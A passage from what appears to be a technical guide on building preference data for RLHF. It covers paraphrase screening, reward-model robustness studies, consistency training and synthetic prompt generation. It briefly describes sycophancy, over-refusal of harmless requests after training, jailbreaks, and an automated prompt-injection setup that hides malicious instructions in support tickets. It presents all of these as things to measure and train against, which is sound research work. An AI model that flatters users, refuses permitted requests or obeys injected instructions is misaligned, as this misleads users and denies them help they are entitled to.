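The team has no measured rates, so it has to start with assumed ones. Suppose 5% of its 40,000 paraphrases have changed in meaning, and half of those now have the wrong response marked as chosen. Suppose also that its screen removes 80% of the changed paraphrases and mistakenly removes 5% of the sound ones.

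| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sound paraphrases | 38,000 | 36,100 |
| Changed, same winner | 1,000 | 200 |
| Changed, different winner | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total | 40,000 | 36,500 |
| Share with a wrong label | 2.5% | 0.55% |

The screen discards 3,500 paraphrases, more than half of which (1,900) still had correct labels. This loss is acceptable because generating another paraphrase takes very little effort and a wrong label is hard to find later.

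In general, the number of wrong labels left is

N × c × f × (1 − s)

where N is the number of paraphrases, c the share that changed in meaning, f the share of those with a flipped label, and s the share of changed paraphrases that the screen removes. If c were 15% instead of 5%, the team would start with 3,000 wrong labels and keep 600 among 33,500 paraphrases, or 1.8%. Reading 200 unscreened paraphrases next to their responses would show which case it is in. A true rate of 5% would come out within about 3 percentage points.

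The formula holds only if the screen removes flipped labels at the same rate as harmless changes. If it removed only half of the flipped labels, 500 wrong labels would remain instead of 200.

The effect of the errors also depends on whether they favour the same kind of response. If most of the 200 come from paraphrases that dropped a length limit, most of them reward short responses. Zhang and colleagues found with lists that a small share of biased pairs can shift a reward model when no other pairs in the data counteract them. The invented team's set has thousands of pairs in which the longer response won, so 200 errors favouring short responses would probably have a smaller effect.

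Screening can't catch labels that were wrong from the start, because it only compares the new wording with the old. If 500 of the team's 10,000 original labels are wrong, an average of four paraphrases per prompt would add about 2,000 more wrong labels, twice as many as the rewording introduced before screening.

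## Training on paraphrases

After screening, the hypothetical team has 36,500 reworded prompts in addition to its 10,000 labelled ones. It can train the reward model on them as extra labelled examples, penalize the reward model for scoring two wordings of a prompt differently, or have the policy respond to them during reinforcement learning.

All of these uses address the same fault, that a reward model's preference can change when only the wording does. *reWordBench* measured this fault in ten leading reward models by altering the items of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. The 28 alterations ranged from paraphrases and typos to stray quotation marks, and most lowered accuracy. In RewardBench's maths items, for example, the correct solution always presents its answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping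 the formats could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

### Two losses for the reward model

Unlike InstructGPT, *reWordBench* trained its reward models on single responses, each with a human score s. The standard loss is the squared difference between s and the reward model's score, r(x, y).

To make the reward model steadier, a language model rewords each response y into a paraphrase ỹ. Treating ỹ as an extra example with the same human score gives this loss:

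(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

The alternative is a consistency penalty, a term that grows as the scores of the two wordings move apart:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. In the main experiment it was 10.

Take a response to the prompt about red wine on a wool rug. Suppose its human score is 3, and the reward model gives it 2.8 but gives its paraphrase 2.0. The loss with an extra example is 0.2² + 1² = 1.04. The loss with the penalty is 0.2² + 10 × 0.8² = 6.44. The table adds two other cases:

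| Score of original | Score of paraphrase | Loss with extra example | Loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.04 | 6.44 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both losses reach zero only when both scores are right. Until then, a change that lowers one loss can raise the other. Lowering the original's score from 2.8 to 2.0 raises the extra-example loss but cuts the penalty loss from 6.44 to 1, because the penalty loss is lower for two equally wrong scores than for one good score and one bad one. If the paraphrase's score were stuck at 2, the penalty loss would be lowest with the original's score at (3 + 10 × 2)/11, or about 2.09, while the extra-example loss would still be lowest at 3. A heavy penalty can therefore make the scores agree more closely but less accurate.

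The penalty term contains no human score, so in principle a team could apply it to responses that nobody has labelled, though *reWordBench* used it only on labelled ones.

A team with preference pairs has to adapt the penalty, most naturally by comparing the gap between the two responses' scores under the original prompt with the gap under its paraphrase. Suppose the gaps are 1 and 0.2. The ordinary losses are then 0.31 and 0.60, so copying the label to the paraphrase gives a total loss of 0.91. Using the penalty instead, with a weight of 10 on the squared difference between the gaps, gives 0.31 + 10 × 0.8² = 6.71, and 95% of that comes from the penalty. *reWordBench* didn't test this version, and a weight of 10 may be far too heavy for it.

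Paraphrases need to be screened for the penalty as much as for the extra examples. If a paraphrase drops a prompt's two-sentence limit, the penalty trains the reward model to ignore that limit.

Extra examples also change how much each label counts. A label whose prompt has six paraphrases counts seven times as much as one whose prompt has none. Dividing each version's loss by the number of versions of that prompt gives the labels equal weight again.

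### What happened on RewardBench

The researchers behind *reWordBench* trained three reward models on HelpSteer2, a data set of open-ended conversations with human scores. One used the standard loss, one the extra examples and one the penalty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases. Each cell below gives accuracy on the original RewardBench items, then on the altered ones:

| Subset | Standard | Extra examples | Penalty |
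|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences between responses, altering the items lowered accuracy by 16.6 points with the standard loss, 12.9 with extra examples and 8.7 with the penalty. The penalty roughly halved the drop, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items. Accuracy on the altered items rose by only 3.6 points with the penalty and half a point with extra examples. Even with the penalty it was 57.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

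The researchers treat accuracy on the altered items as the better guide to performance in real use, since a high score on the original items may partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark. That concern is fair for models tuned to top the leaderboard, but it is less persuasive here because all three models were trained on the same separate data set and differed only in their loss.

On Safety, the standard model stayed the most accurate even after the alterations. The researchers suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but it has no explicit maths or code either, and the penalty still helped on Reasoning. With paraphrases alone, the standard model was the least accurate. Paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points, against 2.4 for the model trained with extra examples and 3.9 for the one trained with the penalty. Subtracting those drops from the original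 accuracies leaves about 73%, 77% and 75%. Training on paraphrases therefore protected against paraphrases on Safety, but it lowered accuracy on the original wording by 5 or 6 points.

The results on Chat Hard are almost the opposite. Paraphrases alone lowered the three models' scores by 6.6, 6.8 and 6.4 points, so training on paraphrases barely helped with paraphrases. Nearly all the gain came from the other alterations, where the average drop fell from 17.1 points to 8.9 with the penalty. The researchers emphasise how well the training carried over to alterations it didn't include, but they don't explain why it helped so little with paraphrases. One possible reason is that the benchmark's paraphrases reword the prompt as well as the responses, while the training paraphrases reworded only the responses. Another is that Chat Hard items depend on small details, which a paraphrase can lose.

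*reWordBench* offers little support for rewording prompts, as the invented team has done. It reports in a footnote that paraphrasing prompts as well did worse in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures. To repeat the published method, the team would have to generate and screen reworded responses. Even then, some shortcuts would remain. Llama was instructed to keep the style of the text, so a long, formal response presumably became another long, formal response.

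The penalty did help when the researchers used the reward model to choose responses. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. A judge preferred the penalty-trained model's choice to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. When the two choices were within three tokens (words or parts of words) of each other in length, the judge preferred the penalty-trained model's choice 58% of the time on RewardBench's prompts and 57% on a second set. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model on the chosen responses and sampled from it once per prompt. In the length-matched comparison, the version fine-tuned on the penalty-trained model's choices won only 52% of the time.

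Each length-matched comparison used 100 to 250 pairs, too few to distinguish 52% from a tie. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also both wrote the paraphrases and judged the responses. A reward model trained on Llama's wording might pick responses that Llama scores highly, and only a comparison by people could rule that out.

### Varying the instructions for the policy

Paraphrases take the least extra work to use in policy optimization, because they need no labels there. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in mathematics, varying the template around each problem but keeping the problem itself the same. A program, rather than a reward model, checked the final answers.

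The training set had 8,523 problems. For each one, the training code picked a template at random from a pool of 13 (35 for one of the three models). The templates specified different formats, including free-form reasoning, marked sections, a check of the work and a step-by-step solution. The policy wrote eight responses using the chosen template. Each response earned 0 or 1 for accuracy, plus up to 1 for following that template's format.

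The underlying algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rewards a response for scoring above its group's average. All eight responses in a group share a template, so none gains an advantage from an easier format. If all eight follow the format and two are correct, the format reward cancels out and only the two correct responses score above average.

Lu and colleagues explain the expected benefit by splitting each policy update into a part that improves reasoning under any template and a part specific to one template's wording. Over many templates, the specific parts should partly cancel, though they would cancel completely only in an idealised case.

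The table gives accuracy averaged over all test questions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes to the policy. *PrAg-PO* builds on the same changes, so it is the closest comparison:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | PrAg-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

The gains over DAPO range from about 1 point to nearly 5, but they are probably somewhat inflated. For every method, Lu and colleagues saved the model at intervals and reported the version that did best on the test benchmarks. The baseline runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while *PrAg-PO* continued to improve past 2,000, so the researchers had more versions of it to choose from. The published error ranges come from running each finished model five times, so they don't measure how much results would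 vary between training runs.

The clearer result is that varied templates kept training useful for longer. Lu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Entropy was smoother than with DAPO, and large swings began later. It was not consistently higher, even though varied templates might be expected to raise it. The templates delayed collapse but did not prevent it, and they seem to have made training steadier without making the policy more random.

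In an ablation, Lu and colleagues kept the varied templates but removed the format rewards. The policy then largely ignored the instructions and wrote free-form solutions, accuracy was lower, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. The variety helped only when the policy was rewarded for producing the different outputs that the instructions called for. This limits what the study shows about paraphrases, because a good paraphrase calls for the same output as its seed, so there is no separate behaviour to reward.

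In RLHF, a reward model may score the same response differently under two wordings of a prompt, whereas a program that checks a number returns the same result under both. A team could give the policy the paraphrase and the reward model the seed prompt. That would remove one source of noise, but the reward model would score responses by the wrong standard whenever the paraphrase had changed what a good response should be.

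### Using the plain prompt as the teacher

Another method needs neither a reward model nor a separate checker. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a model responds well to a plain prompt but badly to an altered one. For example, a model may answer a factual question correctly until the user says they prefer the wrong answer, or refuse a harmful request until someone surrounds it with text designed to get past the refusal (a jailbreak).

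The Google DeepMind researchers first had the model respond to the plain prompt, then fine-tuned it for one pass to give the same response to the altered prompt. This method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work on biased reasoning. Because the model generates its own targets, nobody has to write new ones when the model or the rules for its behaviour change.

They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which acts on the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a prompt. Its loss is the average of

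‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h stands for those internal numbers during training and h₀ for their values in the model before training. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that the two prompts have in common.

In the sycophancy experiments, the training questions included a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, and the test questions were different. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time before training and 64% after ACT. BCT and ACT did about equally well overall. BCT did not lower accuracy on the unaltered questions and raised it slightly on two larger models. Fine-tuning on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did worse than BCT in nearly every comparison.

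The effects on jailbreaks were larger. On one benchmark, BCT cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous. The model answered 75.5% of these after BCT and 88.3% after ACT. The test had fewer than 200 such requests, so both percentages are rough. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they didn't try it.

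They also turned the same material into preference pairs. Each pair used the altered prompt, with the response to the plain prompt as the chosen response and the response to the altered prompt as the rejected one, so no person or judge had to label them. DPO on these pairs often stopped at least as many jailbreaks as BCT, but it led to more refusals of harmless requests. It was the weakest method for reducing sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

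The label in such a pair is right only if the model responds better to the plain prompt. For jailbreaks, the researchers ensured this by keeping only cases where the model refused the plain request and complied with the altered one. With ordinary paraphrases, such as two ways of asking for a packing list, either response may be better, so choosing the one given to the seed prompt would be close to random. The method suits wordings on which the policy is known to do worse, such as slang or text full of typos.

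The model also has to learn which differences to ignore. It should ignore the answer a user favours when asked for the boiling point of water, but not the user's favourite food when asked for a restaurant. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training could make a model ignore too much. The training can also make bad behaviour more consistent if the response to the plain prompt is bad.

### Whether rewording changes only the surface

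Some researchers doubt that paraphrases teach a model much. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* that paraphrases change the wording but not the reasoning. Their method, *EquivAug*, changes the steps of a solution instead. For example, if three boxes each hold 4 red and 5 blue pens, the total can be calculated as 3 × (4 + 5) = 27 or as 3 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 27. *EquivAug* turns a solution into symbols, applies rules of algebra or logic, checks the result with a solver and has a language model write it out again in words.

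Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on original, paraphrased or symbolically changed solutions, and then trained all of them with GRPO. These are the final accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and FOLIO, a set of logic problems:

| Test and model | Original | Paraphrased | EquivAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.87 | 74.52 | 76.95 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 83.00 | 82.90 | 83.09 |
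| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 72.47 | 75.20 | 76.35 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.08 | 62.56 | 65.41 |
| FOLIO, Qwen2.5-3B | 75.61 | 72.51 | 78.27 |
| FOLIO, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.39 | 75.17 | 75.61 |

Paraphrasing was the best method in four of the six settings before reinforcement learning. After it, paraphrasing was no longer the best in any setting, beating the original solutions only with Llama and doing worse with both Qwen models. A team that tested only the fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning, could have reached the wrong conclusion about paraphrasing.

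*EquivAug*'s advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so *EquivAug*'s lead of 0.08 points over the original solutions on the smallest model amounts to one question. In another of the study's experiments, what appears to be the same setup scores 75.06 instead of 76.95, a difference larger than several of the gaps in the table.

These results also don't fully support the claim that paraphrases add only surface variety. Liu and colleagues measured how much the steps differed among five solutions from the same fine-tuned model. On GSM8K, paraphrasing gave by far the lowest score with the smallest model, 0.03 compared with 0.12 for *EquivAug*. With the 3B model, paraphrasing scored 0.19, between the original solutions at 0.16 and *EquivAug* at 0.21.

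The experiment reworded solutions and trained its models on correct answers instead of preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about reworded prompts in RLHF. Close rewordings of prompts barely raise the Vendi score, which supports the objection.

### Edits that still flip preferences

Surface variety would still be valuable if it made reward models reliable under rewording. Searching for the worst wording shows most clearly how unreliable they can be. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) did this for four reward models, including two recent ones with top results on RewardBench.

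The search started from pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked correctly. It found the words in each response that the score was most sensitive to and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, leaving the prompt unchanged. It repeated this up to 15 times, or until the reward model preferred the response it had originally ranked lower.

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two high-ranking models, the search reversed 41.0% of the correct preferences on a set of harmlessness comparisons and 63.1% on questions that test truthfulness. Across all four models and both data sets, the rates ranged from about 28% to 64%. These are worst-case rates, and random paraphrases would reverse far fewer preferences. In *reWordBench*, ordinary paraphrases lowered the standard model's accuracy by between 5 and 12 points.

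Some of the reversals may also be defensible. In one published example, a user says that they feel better when drunk. The preferred response begins by saying that alcohol sounds like something the user turns to for calm. The reworded version opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". Its advice is much the same, but its tone is more flippant, so a person might also score it lower.

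Even so, the worst case matters in RLHF, because a reward model that is stable on average can still score some responses too highly, and training can then push the policy toward those responses.

The same study tried ways to repair the preferences without retraining the reward models. One was a small add-on, trained partly on reworded pairs, that uses a reward model's internal features to adjust its scores. On the Skywork model, it restored 20.5% of the harmlessness preferences and 51.7% of the truthfulness preferences that rewording had reversed. When the reversals came from stock phrases of praise or warning added to the end of a response, it restored 81.3% and 92.3%. Changes spread across many ordinary words seem harder to correct than one suspicious sentence.

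### What the paraphrases are worth

Training on paraphrases can make a model's behaviour more consistent across wordings, though the evidence is stronger for reworded responses and varied templates than for reworded prompts. Before training, the team can check whether rewording a prompt changes which response its current reward model prefers. It could set aside 500 labelled prompts, along with all their paraphrases, and have the model score the old responses under the original wording and a paraphrase. Training on paraphrases is worth trying if the preferred response changes in 75 of the 500 pairs (15%, give or take 3 percentage points), but there is little to gain if it changes in only 10.

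After training, the team should repeat the count and also measure accuracy on the original wording, which fell in every subset of *reWordBench*. The team also needs some prompts whose wording should change which response is preferred, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would get a perfect result on the count. RMGAP tests whether reward models can adjust their preferences to such changes in wording.

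Adding the 36,500 paraphrases will hardly have changed the training set's coverage. If they are spread evenly over the seed prompts, planning still makes up 4% of the set.

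## Generating new prompts

The hypothetical team needs about 910 new planning prompts, and a language model can write that many for a few dollars. It is harder to make them differ from one another and resemble what users send.

### Four ways to have a model write prompts

Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, needs only a set of seed prompts. A program draws a few at random, shows them to a language model as examples, and has the model write another. Given prompts asking for a packing list, a revision timetable and a wedding budget, the model might write one asking for a schedule for repainting a house. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to an existing one and otherwise adds it to the pool, then repeats the process.

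Evol-Instruct (2023) takes one prompt and has the model rewrite it to be harder or more specific. "Plan a week of dinners" might become "Plan a week of dinners for two adults, one of whom can't eat gluten, for under £60", and the next rewrite might rule out using an oven. The model can also rewrite a prompt to require more steps of reasoning, or write a new prompt on a rarer subject in the same field. Each rewrite changes what a good response would be, so unlike a paraphrase, it can't reuse the original prompt's label. After several rewrites, the prompt may also contain contradictory requirements or become something no user would send.

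Magpie (2024) needs no seed prompts. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model writes a message that a user could plausibly send. This costs very little, but the messages reflect the conversations the model learned from, which may differ from those of the team's own users. The basic method also gives little control over the topic.

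Persona Hub (2024) is a large collection of short descriptions of people, which models derived from web text. Adding a description to the instruction changes the prompts the model writes. A planning prompt for "a beekeeper who sells at two weekend markets" might ask for a timetable for bottling honey before a fair. A list of topics works the same way. But personas can produce stereotypes. The model will probably have the beekeeper ask about bees every time, although a real beekeeper also needs help with other things, such as a tax return.

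### What recent recipes use

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert writes that synthetic data came into heavy use only with GPT-4-class models, because earlier models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to generate data or supervise its generation. Fine-tuning sets have grown from the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, an early synthetic set, to more than a million examples.

Personas and evolved prompts are still in use. *Olmo 3* lists about 260,000 prompts in the DPO data for its Instruct models. Roughly 13% come from persona-based sets and 5% from Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of coding prompts made with a version of Evol-Instruct. Another 12% come from WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations. No Magpie set appears by name in Olmo 3's published lists of prompts for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

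*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the smallest model in its Nemotron 3 family, describes generating prompts from personas and fixed requirements. A language model plays a user with a given persona and writes a request that includes a given instruction, such as a word limit, that a program can check. The program discards conversations in which the response violates the instruction, and a judge removes those in which the response follows it only superficially.

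The personas come from a set modelled on the population of the United States, and Olmo 3's developers used the same set for some of their prompts. A team with users elsewhere would need different personas. NVIDIA's generation tool, described in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), can work from a team's seed data, and a tutorial shows how to customize the persona sets.

When a question needs a correct answer, the Nemotron developers often start from a source that contains the answer. For the Nano model, they generated 135,000 question-answering tasks from reference documents. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers the family's largest model, describes search questions built by following four to eight links between facts in Wikidata, a public database. Unlike questions a model invents, these come with their answers.

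For ordinary chat, both Nemotron reports start from real users' messages, taken from WildChat and other open collections. Models write only the later turns. In the Ultra recipe, the simulated user follows handwritten strategies, such as challenging an assumption or applying the response to a new situation.

### Why more samples don't fill the gaps

A model that generates prompts with no set topic will mostly write about common things. If it produces a question about tenancy deposits once in every 10,000 prompts on average, a team that generates 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of getting none. A team that generates 100,000 can expect about ten, but they will still make up only 0.01% of the set.

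Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, ran into this at Meta while training Llama 3 8B Base, a model with no instruction training. They wanted to see how far the model could get on its own synthetic data and very few labels. They generated the prompts in four steps:

1. They took 5,000 seed prompts from an open instruction data set.
2. They repeatedly showed the base model three to five random seeds and had it write a new prompt. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million.
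3. They sorted these into 1 million clusters by similarity, using the model's internal representations of the text.
4. For each round of training, they chose 50,000 clusters and took one unused prompt from each.

The clusters were needed because the 100 million prompts were skewed towards requests such as a plan for a three-day trip to Seattle. Long or specialized prompts, such as a medical question with symptoms and lab results, were rare.

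Suppose one cluster holds 10,000 requests for trip plans and another holds five questions about lab results. Drawing 50,000 prompts at random from the whole pool would yield about five trip plans per round, but a lab question only once in 400 rounds. If the researchers drew clusters at random instead, each cluster would have the same 5% chance of supplying a prompt. Ten rounds use at most 500,000 prompts, or 0.5% of the pool, so the method generates far more prompts than it uses and selects carefully among them.

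In each round the model wrote 200 responses to every prompt, a judge picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the winners from all rounds so far. To test the clustering, they compared 50,000 diversified prompts with 50,000 random ones from the same pool. The scores below come from a reward model. The "seed data only" column gives the model's scores before it had trained on any synthetic prompts:

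| Benchmark | Seed data only | Random prompts | Diversified prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 8.27 | 8.30 | 8.34 |
| MT-Bench | 7.36 | 7.23 | 7.47 |
| Self-Reward | 7.89 | 7.97 | 8.01 |
| Arena-Hard | 7.54 | 7.53 | 7.66 |
| AlpacaEval | 7.87 | 7.92 | 7.97 |
| Average | 7.78 | 7.79 | 7.89 |

Yasunaga and colleagues emphasise that diversified prompts beat random ones on every benchmark. More strikingly, random prompts produced almost no improvement over the seed data, and nearly all of the gain came from choosing prompts by cluster. The diversified model's average equals the published score after one round of synthetic training, so the test apparently covers a single round.

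The differences are small, however, and the researchers don't report repeated training runs. The largest gap is on MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts. Still, that gap fits their explanation that random sampling selects too few long and difficult requests, since MT-Bench and Arena-Hard contain more of these.

They also tested whether more prompts would help with the same amount of compute. The average was 7.80 with 100,000 prompts and 100 responses to each, 7.89 with 50,000 prompts and 200 responses to each, and 7.88 with 25,000 prompts and 400 responses to each.

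After ten rounds, the model's responses received an average score of 8.22 from GPT-4o, compared with 8.25 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's official version, which was trained with millions of human annotations. In a separate comparison that corrects for length, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo 22.8% of the time, compared with 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

ALMA used 9,000 labelled examples. People scored 4,000 responses from 0 to 10 to train the judge, and the other 5,000 examples were the seed prompts with their existing responses. Most of the improvement came from the seed examples, which raised GPT-4o's average score from 4.00 to 7.94. The ten synthetic rounds added the last 0.28, but they also relied on a better judge and very large numbers of responses, so the new prompts explain only part of that gain. No people graded the final model, and Yasunaga and colleagues left safety training for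 future work.

The method reduces the need for labels but not for computing. The whole process used 512 high-end GPUs for about five days, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost over $120,000, far more than a team with $5,000 could afford.

### Filling a known gap on a small budget

The hypothetical team already knows what is missing, so it can set quotas before generating anything and doesn't need 100 million prompts. For example, it could list 13 kinds of plan, such as meals, travel, revision and moving house, and 14 situations that affect a plan, such as a tight budget or a newborn baby. Five prompts for each of the 182 combinations would give 910 prompts.

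Quotas cover only the categories that somebody listed, so the details of new prompts should come from real ones. About 48 of the 400 logged prompts that the team tagged are about planning. After removing personal information, the team can use most of these as seeds, so that the new prompts have the length, vagueness and odd phrasing of real ones. If the logs contain several hundred more planning prompts and users have agreed to their use, the team should add those to the training set before generating new ones.

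The share of real prompts needs a limit too. Olmo 3's developers decided early to take at most 35% of their DPO prompts from WildChat. Their only explanation is a footnote suggesting that anyone who had spent a month reading WildChat would do the same.

Adding prompts in a category doesn't guarantee better results in it. When Olmo 3's developers increased the share of code prompts in their DPO data, scores on code tests fell. They suggest that the contrast between the two responses in a pair matters as well as the prompt's subject. They chose their final mix by training on nine candidates and comparing each with a nearly uniform sample. This takes a lot of compute but is more reliable than setting a quota for each category.

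The prompts then have to pass several filters, one of which removes near-copies. This filter can count shared word sequences, as the team did for paraphrases, but it also has to compare meanings to catch two requests for the same meal plan in different words. For one set of maths prompts, Olmo 3's developers grouped questions from three large collections by meaning and kept one from each group. They also removed training examples that overlapped heavily with their test sets.

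Another filter checks that the model can answer the prompt. Generators readily write prompts like "Summarize the attached report" with no report attached, or "Plan the party using the guest list I sent you". A judge can flag these if the team asks it whether the prompt includes everything needed to respond. Some prompts are complete but don't suit the model. Olmo 3's developers removed requests for images from WildChat and thinned out the greetings. The team should still keep a few incomplete prompts, because real users send them and the best response is to ask for what is missing.

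The last filter concerns difficulty. Under GRPO, a prompt teaches nothing if all the responses in its group score the same. With right-or-wrong scoring and eight responses per prompt, the chance of this is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

where p is the probability that the policy answers correctly. If p is 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted. If p is 0.95, about 66% are. This is why the Nemotron Nano recipe drops tasks that the model always solves, and why Olmo 3's developers removed maths prompts that their base model solved eight times out of eight. NVIDIA also kept each subject's share of a training batch fixed and moved from easier tasks to harder ones as training went on.

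A planning prompt has no right answer to check responses against, so the team has to judge the prompt by the spread of reward-model scores across several responses. If the scores are all about the same, people and judges will probably struggle to choose between the responses too. If every response scores badly, the prompt may be valuable or broken, and someone has to read it to find out which.

If these filters remove a third of the prompts, the team should generate eight for each combination instead of five. That makes 1,456 prompts, of which about 970 would remain.

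### Do synthetic prompts match real ones?

Olmo 3's developers ran two sets of experiments that bear on this. They fine-tuned a model on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 more from a single category. One base mix contained only reasoning data, and the other was a general mix. The scores come from IFEval and from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat:

| Training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
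|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mix | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning mix + real chat prompts | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| Reasoning mix + persona prompts | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| General mix | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| General mix + WildChat | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| General mix + prompts with checkable constraints | 5.5 | 74.1 |

When added to the reasoning mix, persona prompts improved chat nearly as much as real prompts did. The model had seen little ordinary conversation, so almost any general data might have helped. When added to the general mix, WildChat more than tripled the chat score, while prompts built around checkable constraints left it unchanged. Real prompts improved chat the most, while synthetic prompts were most effective for the narrow skill they were designed to improve.

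Both comparisons are less clear because the responses differed as well as the prompts. In the reasoning experiments, different models wrote the responses to the real and the persona prompts, and a program removed the incorrect responses to the persona prompts. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to preference pairs. A cleaner test would give one model the same number of real and synthetic prompts on the same topics, label the responses the same way, train a model on each set, and test both on real prompts that neither set contains.

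The same experiments provide very little evidence about safety, because the benchmarks measured general ability. Adding safety data raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9 with the reasoning mix and lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 with the general mix.

Real harmful prompts are rare in most logs, so developers have more reason to generate them. In the Ultra recipe, one model hides a malicious instruction in material, such as a support ticket, that another model reads while doing a harmless task. The first model keeps rewriting the instruction until the second follows it, and only successful attacks enter the data. But the target was the smaller Nano model, and an attack that works on it may not resemble what a human attacker would try on the larger one.

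NVIDIA also translated its 45,000 English safety examples into six languages. It then translated each result back into English and dropped those that had drifted too far from the original, about 10–15% in each language. The translated requests are still ones that English speakers would make, and Japanese speakers may make different risky requests.

A training set that includes harmful prompts also needs harmless ones. The Nano recipe balances the two, which helps to avoid the needless refusals that Irpan and colleagues saw. The invented team would therefore pair a prompt about getting into somebody else's email account with one about recovering the user's own account.

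### Permission to train on the output

Before generating prompts, the team should read the terms of the model that will write them. Commercial providers' terms can forbid using output to build a competing model, and open models may have conditions too. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA data set written partly by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that data has to meet the redistribution and usage requirements of both the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

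Checking late whether synthetic data can be used commercially can mean discarding much of it. NVIDIA wanted to use an open set of about 97,000 synthetic search sessions for the Ultra model, but only about 21,700 remained after it removed those whose sources it couldn't clear for commercial use. If the team records which model wrote each prompt, it can later remove one model's prompts without discarding the rest.

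## Generating and labelling pairs of responses

About 970 of the hypothetical team's new planning prompts passed the filters. Each one still needs two responses and a label before it can be used to train the reward model. The team can't afford to have people write and compare that many responses, so models will have to do most of the writing and comparing.

### Four sources of responses

The most direct way to get pairs is to sample several responses to each prompt from the policy itself and pair the best with the worst, as Zhang and colleagues did for DPO. These pairs contain mistakes the policy actually makes. But if all the responses are bad, the chosen one will be too.

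Generating responses with several models gives a wider range of ideas and mistakes. UltraFeedback, an open preference data set from 2023, has four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 models. Responses from different models differ in style as well as quality, and training on them can pass on those models' habits.

Developers can also pair a strong model's response with a weak model's and always mark the strong model's response as chosen. This needs no judge, but the label is wrong whenever the weak model's response is better.

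The last option is to add a known flaw to a copy of a response. Given a week's plan of gluten-free dinners, a model could put couscous, which contains wheat, into Thursday's meal and leave the rest unchanged. The two responses have the same length, tone and layout, so only the couscous can explain the label.

### Seven ways of making pairs, compared

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source matters. They fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and safety data. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs made in seven ways. The prompts were always the same, with 10,000 from UltraFeedback to test general ability and 10,000 from SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful requests, to test safety.

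Each model's average score over five general benchmarks varied by no more than 2 percentage points, whichever pairs the model trained on. Some larger changes on individual benchmarks cancelled out. One Mistral model scored 47% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, after training on UltraFeedback's original pairs, but 37% after training on GPT-4o's responses paired with its own. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, was 39% with the original pairs and 50% with the GPT-4o pairs.

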